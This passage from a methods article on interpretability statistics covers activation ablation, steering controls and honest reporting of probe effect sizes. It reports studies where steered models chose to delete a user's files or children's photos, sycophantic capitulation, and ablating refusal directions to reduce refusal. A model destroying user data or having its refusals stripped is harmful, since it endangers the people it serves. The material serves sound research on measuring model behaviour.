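They then tested whether the models used the direction. For a direction ŵ of length 1, ablation changes each activation h to

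h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

In the first section's two-coordinate example, removing the component along the direction moves the average true statement from (3, 1) to (1, 2), where the average false statement already is. Aamir and Bin Adil removed the component at every layer so that later layers couldn't write it back. They compared the flip rate with and without the ablation on questions they had not used to build the direction.

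| Model | Held-out AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Flip rate without ablation | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.632 | 0.580 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.710 | 0.602 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.778 | 0.574 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Ablation removed about a quarter of the flips in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and had no detectable effect in the other two models. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether the model uses the direction, and that significance against shuffled labels does not.

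### How much three models can support

The result for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen is fairly solid, because its interval excludes zero and comes from held-out questions. The evidence for the claim about probe quality, which concerns a trend across models, is much weaker.

The three effects do not rise steadily with AUROC. The point estimate was −2.1 for the weakest probe, +1.4 for the middle one and −4.8 for the strongest. If probe quality were unrelated to the effect of ablation, the best probe would still have the largest effect one time in three. The interval for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen also includes −4.8, so the data can't rule out an effect as large as the one in the bigger Qwen. Judging from the widths of the intervals, the two Qwen effects differ by only about one standard error. The Llama effect differs from that of the larger Qwen by about two and a half standard errors, but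 those models differ in family, training and layer as well as in AUROC. Llama also fell into repetition loops on 13 per cent of episodes in the software used for ablation, with or without the intervention.

A fourth model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, could have helped. It passed the threshold at 0.720 and the study plan required an ablation, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed the ablation to stay within their budget. They predict that it would have no effect, which can be tested.

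The study also lacks a random-direction ablation. Aamir and Bin Adil treat the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen as their negative control, reasoning that if ablation simply disturbed a model, removing a rejected direction would change its behaviour too. A better control would stay within the same model and ablate other directions in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Directions drawn uniformly at random would be too weak a control, because a typical direction in a space of thousands of dimensions carries very little of the variance, and removing it changes almost nothing. Directions computed from shuffled labels have the right covariance, so they make a fairer comparison.

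The direction could also partly reflect the wording of the objection. Each question appears once with each kind of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always involve different objections. Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of this when they scored individual attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, 57 per cent of the heads in the first layer beat their shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25 per cent in the middle layers, although a first-layer head can hardly encode whether the model is about to give in.

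They built a separate direction for each kind of objection. All 46 cosines between these directions were positive, so the capitulation direction isn't just a detector of objection type. But some were as low as 0.10 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. A baseline that predicted flips from objection type alone would have shown how much of the 0.778 it could explain.

### Why an ablation can find nothing

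Even if ablating the 0.632 direction truly had no effect, the model might still use a capitulation signal, because the direction might be a poor estimate of that signal.

If the estimated direction lies at an angle θ to the true one, ablating it leaves a separation of Δ sin θ, where Δ is the true separation before ablation. A poor estimate can therefore leave much of the separation in place.

| 100 sentences per class, Δ = 2 | Angle to the true direction | Best possible d after ablation | Best possible accuracy after ablation |
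|---|---|---|---|
| D = 50 | 27° | 0.89 | 67% |
| D = 4,096 | 78° | 1.95 | 84% |

In 4,096 dimensions, removing the estimated direction would leave nearly all of the concept in place, so even a model that relied completely on the concept would behave almost as before. This could also explain the pattern Aamir and Bin Adil report. A probe with a low AUROC may point in roughly the wrong direction, so removing it does little whether or not the model uses the concept. Their practical advice, that a barely significant probe is a poor basis for an intervention, would still hold.

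The concept may also occupy more than one direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026), whose subtitle says that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity, covers networks trained on formal tasks. For parity (whether a count is odd or even), removing one direction produced the full drop in accuracy. For a bracket-matching task, somewhat more than one had to be removed from the early layers of one type of network. The title suggests training a new probe on what is left after ablating a direction. If the new probe still reads the concept, the ablation was incomplete.

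An ablation that has no effect can also mean that the model does not use the information the probe detects. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which internal features of Llama-3.2-1B feed a probe and which feed the model's next-word prediction. Ablating the features that fed only the probe changed the probe's score but never changed the model's top prediction, for any of four concepts. Ablating the features that fed only the prediction changed the top prediction every time and barely changed the probe's score. These results partly follow from the experiment's selection of features that feed the probe and not the output. Still, the probe used such features, so part of its score reflected information that did not affect the model's next word.

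### Why steering needs random vectors of the same length

Steering adds a vector, whereas ablation removes one. Adding any long vector disturbs the model and makes it behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the concept. Adding random vectors of the same length measures that disturbance.

Ferrara added the pain direction of Tagliabue and colleagues to Llama-3.1-8B while it completed ten neutral prompts that ended in "I feel:". He measured the dose as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the activations. Without steering, none of the completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". At doses of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, such words appeared in 3, 9 and 10 of the 10 completions. With a fear vector or a random vector of the same length, the count was never above 1 of 10. These controls strengthen the case for the pain direction. However, words of physical pain appeared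 in none of the 160 completions, and about half of the completions with words like "guilty" gave them in lists such as "a) Guilty b) Happy".

In a second task, the control changes the conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between two buttons. One would relieve its pain and delete either all of the user's files or the photographs of their children, and the other was connected to nothing.

| Vector added | Chose to delete the files | Chose to delete the photographs |
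|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Random, same length | 35.6% | 26.7% |
| Sadness | 39.6% | 24.3% |
| Pain | 48.0% | 36.6% |

The pain direction raises file deletion by 44.5 points over the unsteered model. A random vector raises it by 32 points, or 72 per cent as much, and the proportion is the same for deleting photographs. Most of the effect therefore comes from steering itself, and a comparison with the unsteered model alone would have made all of it look like an effect of pain. The effect was more specific when the alternative was turning on a desk lamp, a harmless action. Qwen2.5-32B then deleted the photographs in 80.2 per cent of trials with the pain vector, 29.2 per cent with a sadness vector and 22.5 per cent with a random vector.

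One random vector is not enough as a control, because random vectors differ in their effects. In the 32-billion-parameter model, three of them produced harmful choices in 11.9 to 27.5 per cent of trials on the two relief buttons. Tagliabue and colleagues used 100 random vectors in one check. On buttons that promised relief, the pain vector had a larger effect than only 78 of them, which gives p = 23/101, or 0.23, by the formula for shuffled labels.

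Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts, because it may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. For his main experiments, Ferrara therefore rescaled each random vector until it changed the model's next-word probabilities as much as the pain vector did, to within 3 per cent. The rescaled vectors had between 0.94 and 1.31 times the length of the pain vector. Random vectors can't remove every artefact, and randomising the order of the options is a separate precaution. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the pain vector led to file deletion in 67.3 per cent of trials when the delete button came first in the description and in 9.4 per cent when it came second, so much of the effect was a shift towards the first option.

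### Detecting, steering and removing

If steering works and the random vectors do nothing, the researcher knows that pushing the activations along the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. This doesn't establish whether the model's activations move along that direction when it behaves this way without steering.

Steering commonly takes a model far outside its normal operating range. In the running example with 4,096 dimensions, activations are about 64 long and the two classes are 2 apart. A steering vector with a dose of 0.6 is about 38 long, or 19 times the distance between the classes. Real activations are not spherical, and the ratio will often be smaller. In the pain study, 140 conversations with insults and gaslighting, with no vector added, produced no choices of the harmful button in 560 opportunities, although such conversations do activate the pain direction.

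Whether a model uses a direction also depends on which behaviour is tested. Ferrara asked steered models whether anything had changed in their internal state. A probe at the point where the model forms its answer distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, yet Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. The added vector affected which button the model pressed but not what it reported. A short round of extra training taught most of the tested models to report the vector correctly on tasks they had not seen.

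Another forum post from 2026 compares using a direction to detect a behaviour, to steer it, and to remove it by ablation. The researcher built directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in several open models, by the difference of means and by logistic regression, and tested each direction in all three ways. Steering changed the behaviour steadily with the dose in every case, but removal often failed.

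| Behaviour and model | Effect of removing the difference-of-means direction | Effect of removing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama 3 | Less refusal | Less refusal |
| Refusal, Gemma 2 | 3 points more refusal | Less refusal |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3 | Less sycophancy | No detectable effect |
| Refusal, Mistral 7B | No reduction | No reduction at three of four stages of training |

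The proposed explanation is that a difference of means contains a part that drives the behaviour and a part that only accompanies it, such as formality or sentence length. Steering with the difference works because it includes some of the driving part, but removing the difference may delete mostly the accompanying part. In Gemma 2, removing the direction raised refusal by 3 points. When the main axis of variation within the classes was taken out before the direction was built, removing the direction lowered refusal by 17 points.

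This post is also unreviewed. It reports held-out AUROCs of at least 0.91 in every case, but lists 0.49 for the difference of means in Mistral. Its rule for choosing between the two kinds of direction uses a threshold that the researcher picked after seeing the same results. The objections above about null ablations also apply to its failures to remove a behaviour. The successes are easier to interpret. If removing a direction lowers the rate of a behaviour on ordinary inputs, and removing comparable control directions does not, then the model was relying on something along that direction when it produced the behaviour.

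## Reporting effect size and held-out accuracy together

Many papers that claim a learned representation do no ablation and rely on one or two separation scores. Readers can judge those scores only if the authors say which sentences they used to compute them. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* recommends reporting performance on the training data and especially on the validation data.

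### What each figure can be used for

An in-sample d measures how well the final vector separates the sentences used to build it. It helps rank data sets with the same n and D, and it gives a rough upper limit on held-out performance, since a direction that barely separates its own training sentences is unlikely to do better on others. A held-out d, AUROC or accuracy estimates performance on new sentences of the same kind.

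Each baseline rules out one other source of the score. Shuffled labels rule out the fitting procedure, and random directions rule out an arbitrary projection. A text-only classifier rules out one way of predicting the labels from the words, and an untrained network rules out the architecture and input alone.

For the running example with 50 dimensions, 100 sentences per class and a true separation of 2, the report would look like this.

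| Figure | Cohen's d | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample, real labels | 2.24 | How far apart the final vector puts its own 200 training sentences |
| In-sample, shuffled labels | about 1.0 | How far apart the same procedure puts classes that mean nothing |
| Held-out, real labels | 1.79 | How far apart the vector should put new sentences of the same kind (81.5% accuracy) |
| Held-out, shuffled labels | about 0 | No sign that the test sentences leaked into the fitting |
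| Typical random direction | 0.28 | How far apart an arbitrary projection puts the classes |

Computing the 1.79 requires new sentences, while five-fold cross-validation on the original 200 sentences would give about 1.75. The table has no rows for a text-only baseline or an untrained network because the simulation contains no words and no network. A table for real activations should include both, scored on the same folds as the probe.

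The real and accidental parts of the separation add as squares, so the true value is √(2.24² − 1.0²) = 2.0. Subtracting the shuffled 1.0 directly from 2.24 would understate it.

Reporting both versions of d also lets a reader judge how close the estimated direction is to the true one. In the spherical model, the held-out d divided by the in-sample d is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. Here the ratio is 1.79/2.24 = 0.80, so about 80 per cent of the vector's squared length lies along the true direction and the rest is sampling noise. In 4,096 dimensions the ratio is 0.43/9.27, or less than 5 per cent. This matters to anyone who plans to steer with the vector or ablate it. On real activations, where the variances are unequal, the ratio is only a rough guide.

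### Checking whether two reported figures agree

Suppose a paper reports both figures from the first section, d = 4 and a cross-validated accuracy of 75 per cent, for the same direction. A d of 4 implies an accuracy of 97.7 per cent, so the authors probably computed d in-sample.

A reader can test this explanation by calculating how many effective dimensions it requires. With 100 sentences per class, a difference-of-means direction would show this gap from fitting alone if the activations had about 500 effective dimensions, which is possible. With 1,000 sentences per class, it would take about 5,000, more than the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama 2-7B activation, so fitting alone can't explain the gap unless many of the sentences are near-duplicates.

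Unequal spread could also contribute to the mismatch, but only slightly when the class means are this far apart. If one class has five times the spread of the other and both are normal, a midpoint threshold still classifies 96 per cent correctly at d = 4. The shape of the distributions can't explain the mismatch either. By Cantelli's inequality, at most s²/(s² + a²) of a class with standard deviation s can lie more than a beyond its mean on one side. With a pooled standard deviation of 1, the midpoint is 2 from each mean, so for classes of equal size the average error is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. The two reported figures therefore can't both come from the same scores with a midpoint threshold.

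Unequal spread matters more when d is small. At d = 1, a fivefold difference in spread raises the midpoint accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent. Noël warns that the AUROC formula assumes equal covariances, which multiple-choice and free-form prompts do not have. But Austin and Steyerberg showed that the formula still works for normally distributed scores with unequal spread, so AUROC is the better figure for this check.

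A badly placed threshold can produce the mismatch from a single set of scores. At d = 4, accuracy would fall to 75 per cent only if the threshold sat on the mean of one class, so that the probe got half of that class wrong and almost none of the other. This can happen when researchers carry a threshold over from another data set. The AUROC would still be 0.998.

The authors may also have averaged scores before computing d. If each data point is the mean score of nine independent sentences, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of three, so a d of 1.35 per sentence, which gives 75 per cent accuracy, becomes 4.05 per group. Both figures would be correct, but the d would describe groups of sentences and the accuracy would describe single sentences.

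### When a reliable difference classifies almost nothing

The opposite error is to conclude from a statistically reliable difference between two groups that individual cases can be told apart. Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, found this error in a widely publicized study by ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney, which concluded that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously.

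Participants in that study watched two filmed interrogations, one of a liar and one of a truth-teller. When asked directly who was lying, they were right 49.6 per cent of the time. In a second task, a picture of one of the suspects flashed too briefly to see consciously, and participants then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into the categories "truth" and "lie". They were faster when the word matched the suspect in the picture. The difference was significant (p = 0.03), and ten Brinke and colleagues took it as evidence of accurate unconscious judgement.

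The average gain was 4.4 milliseconds, and a participant's reaction times had a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds across trials. The d for single trials is therefore 0.03, which the formula Φ(d/2) converts to an accuracy of 50.6 per cent. Franz and von Luxburg used reaction time to classify trials as matching or non-matching. A median split was correct on 50.6 per cent of trials, and a threshold trained on half of each participant's trials was correct on 49.3 per cent of the other half.

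They also tried every possible threshold on all of each participant's trials and kept the best, which gave an average accuracy of 53.7 per cent. They use this in-sample score legitimately, as an upper bound on any threshold's accuracy on those data. It is no better than the 54 per cent that people usually achieve when judging lies, which ten Brinke and colleagues had called incompetent.

Ten Brinke and colleagues reported an effect size and still made the mistake. They calculated a d for each of the 66 participants, then a second d across those 66 values, which came to 0.27. This measures how consistently the participants showed the effect, not how well one trial reveals the hidden suspect. A single-trial d of 0.27 would correspond to an accuracy of only 55 per cent, and a d of 0.2 to 54 per cent.

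In probing studies, researchers can mistake a statistically significant difference for a large one, because they can easily collect thousands of sentences. For two independent groups of n sentences each, the t statistic is d√(n/2). With 10,000 sentences per class, a held-out d of 0.05 gives t = 3.5 and p < 0.001, but the probe classifies only 51 per cent of the sentences correctly.

Aoki and colleagues reported both significance and effect size. In their test of whether models can control their own activations, 45 of 120 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple tests, but every effect size was below 0.5. With a d of 0.5, individual cases can be classified with only 60 per cent accuracy. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if its held-out accuracy is significantly above the null distribution and its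 mean accuracy is at least 5 per cent higher than the null. The threshold is 5 per cent because probes at a point in the sentence before the critical region had differed from the null by up to 2.62 per cent.

### Rewriting a results sentence

An invented sentence that uses the running example's numbers shows how the figures get conflated:

> The honesty direction separates honest from dishonest sentences with a very large effect (d = 2.24, p < 0.001) and 81 per cent cross-validated accuracy, showing that the model has learned to represent honesty.

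The sentence presents an in-sample d next to a held-out accuracy as if both described the same scores. If the p-value comes from a t-test on the in-sample scores, it is worthless, because the in-sample d of 1.0 that shuffled labels produce would give t = 7.1 and also pass. The conclusion about learning needs baselines that the sentence doesn't mention. A correct version is longer:

> We built a difference-of-means direction from 100 honest and 100 dishonest sentences at layer 14 (4,096 coordinates, effective dimension about 50), a layer we had fixed in advance. Its in-sample d is 2.24, compared with an average of 1.0 over 1,000 label shuffles. In five-fold cross-validation with whole templates held out, d is 1.75 and accuracy is 81 per cent (95 per cent interval 73 to 89). No shuffle reached this accuracy (p = 0.001). Activations at this layer therefore distinguish honest from dishonest sentences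 in new templates of this kind. We did not test a text-only classifier or an untrained network, so we make no claim about what the model has learned.

Readers need the following details to interpret the numbers.

- The number of sentences per class, and the number of independent templates or topics they come from.
- The number of coordinates and the effective dimension at the layer.
- The estimator, including any denoising, rescaling or penalty on the weights, and which of these steps the authors recomputed within each fold.
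- The rule for choosing the layer, and how many layers and settings the authors tried. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* describes reporting only the best of many models as misleading, and recommends nested cross-validation where no independent data set exists.
- The grouping of the folds and what it leaves untested.
- Intervals for the held-out figures, and how the authors computed them.
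- The number of label shuffles. With 20 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. A team that tests 25 models and divides the 5 per cent threshold by 25 needs at least 499 shuffles per model.

The baseline and the real score need to use the same rule for choosing a layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that shuffling the labels of a probe for correct medical answers reduced its AUROC from between 0.71 and 0.77 to 0.488, averaged across all layers. At the best layer, the shuffled scores averaged about 0.56 over four models and four styles of text, and one reached 0.622. If the real scores also come from the best layer, they should be compared with 0.56. They are still higher, but by a smaller margin than with 0.488.

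*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) is a good example of how to report fold grouping. Its probe predicts which of nine positions in a passage the experimenters altered. The paper states that all nine versions of a passage stay in one fold and that the features are standardised with the mean and standard deviation of the training folds. It also prevents the most likely misreading by stating in one line that sentences and concepts can recur across folds, so the scores do not test performance on unseen ones.

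Intervals need care because they measure scatter and ignore bias. Aoki and colleagues give the standard error of d as

√((n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀))),

where n₁ and n₀ are the class sizes. For the in-sample d of 2.24, this gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.89 to 2.59, which excludes the 1.79 that the vector achieves on new sentences. In 4,096 dimensions, the interval around 9.27 runs from 8.3 to 10.2, and the true separation is 2.

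Cross-validated scores also vary more than simple formulas predict, because the folds overlap. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that an AUROC pooled over folds varied 1.4 times as much as one from a single held-out split of the same size. The shuffled-label runs in the running example gave about the same factor. The interval of 73 to 89 per cent in the rewritten passage is therefore 1.4 times as wide as the one from the simple formula. The extra width is a precaution, because the factor may be smaller when the probe has a real signal.

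### Two published sets of recommendations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a reporting procedure for interpretability methods in general. Authors should specify the behaviour and inputs they are explaining, and report how well the best explanation of the chosen kind fits and whether other explanations fit equally well. They should also give the uncertainty, test against named null models, and state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The paper treats its formal notation for this procedure as optional and requires only nulls, uncertainty and scope. Its list of failure modes includes a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Presenting an in-sample d as evidence about new sentences is one such mismatch.

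Noël addresses one method, the difference-of-means direction that researchers apply to new prompts. He recommends reporting the score for every prompt wording instead of a summary, along with what a direction without content scores under the same rules, scaled by that baseline's own spread. He also wants authors to state every processing choice. To measure the effect of such choices, he wrote 12 versions of a published method, all consistent with its description. They differed in details such as which layers counted towards the maximum and whether the opening token was included in the average. These choices accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance in the score, more than any other factor he measured and far more than the differences between models.

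The two papers agree that a baseline has to go through the same procedure as the real score, but they need different numbers of draws. *Dead Salmons* argues that 20 can suffice, since the p-value is valid for any number of draws and 20 is just enough for it to fall below 0.05. Noël used 200 because he divides the margin over the baseline by the baseline's standard deviation. With 20 draws, that standard deviation is uncertain by about 16 per cent, so a margin of 2.0 standard deviations could easily come out as 1.7 or 2.4. There is little reason to stop at 20 when each draw takes little compute, as with a difference of means on stored activations.

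They also treat the prompts differently. *Dead Salmons* allows an author to declare one set of prompts as the target and test how sensitive the result is to other data sets. Noël's results suggest that this is enough for a claim about one model on one kind of prompt, but not for ranking models. In the study he re-analysed, resampling the prompts moved the best layer across a median of 26 per cent of the network, so he recommends reporting the distribution of best layers instead of a single one.

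Recommendations can also come from using the same data twice. An earlier version of Noël's paper advised authors to exclude the first and last layers when searching for the best one, a rule he had chosen by looking at the results it improved. When he tested the rule on new wordings, it changed how reliably the score ranked models by somewhere between −0.283 and +0.244, and he withdrew the advice.

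Neither list explicitly recommends computing effect size on held-out sentences. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* does, and it treats any raw separation as suspect when the dimension exceeds the number of sentences, unless the separation has been corrected for this. In-sample effect size can also be inflated when the ratio of dimensions to sentences is lower. The running example has half as many dimensions as sentences per class, and its in-sample d is still 25 per cent above the held-out one.

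### Small data sets

Cross-validation lets researchers with few sentences measure held-out performance without reserving a separate test set. The in-sample effect size is also most misleading when there is little data. With 30 sentences per class in the running example, the in-sample d is about 1.8 with shuffled labels and 2.7 with the real ones. The five-fold d would be about 1.4 with the real labels, and its standard deviation under shuffled labels would be near 0.36, so even 60 sentences could show that the separation is real.

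Published advice differs on how to hold out data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* suggests a single split as the simpler option because its error is known exactly. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a systematic review, describes random splitting as the main source of poor validation in its field and prefers cross-validation or the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement.

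For 200 sentences, five-fold cross-validation is a better choice than a single split. If there is no signal, the AUROC from a single split with 40 test sentences has a standard error of about 0.09. The standard error for five-fold cross-validation is about 0.06, even after multiplying by 1.4. A single split that tests on half of the sentences is as precise, but it leaves only 50 sentences per class to build the direction, compared with 80 in five-fold cross-validation.

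A small data set limits how many choices the researcher can make. The psychiatry review found that only 25 of 110 cross-validated models kept all selection and tuning inside the folds or fixed the predictors in advance. With a data set of 60 sentences, nested cross-validation leaves very few sentences for choosing a layer, so fixing the layer beforehand is usually better.

Some data sets are too small for any method to detect a weak effect. By the formula in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, a researcher needs about 206 held-out sentences to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.60 at the 5 per cent level, and about twice as many if the AUROC is pooled over folds. For a true AUROC of 0.70, 52 held-out sentences are enough.

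### When the gap is small

An in-sample figure is sometimes harmless because it is close to the held-out one, as in the pain study. But readers could see this only because Tagliabue and colleagues published both figures, since the size of the gap can't be determined from the in-sample score alone.

A gap can also look smaller than it is. The difference between 2.24 and 1.79 may seem minor, but on 200 new sentences these values correspond to about 26 and 37 expected errors.

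A small gap between the in-sample and cross-validated scores also does not prove that the cross-validated score is sound. Leaked paraphrases, as in the earlier coin-flip example, raise the cross-validated score towards the in-sample one, and the two then agree because both are too high.

A small gap in one data set doesn't imply a small gap in the next, because the gap depends on the number of sentences, the effective dimension and the true separation. *Description, prediction and causation* describes a simulation with 100 cases and 50 predictors unrelated to the outcome. The regression explained 60 per cent of the variance in-sample, which for two equal classes would correspond to a d of about 2.4. Keeping only the four best predictors lowered the figure to 18 per cent, a d of about 0.9, with a very small p-value. The true value is zero for both models, although the smaller one's result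 looks more believable.
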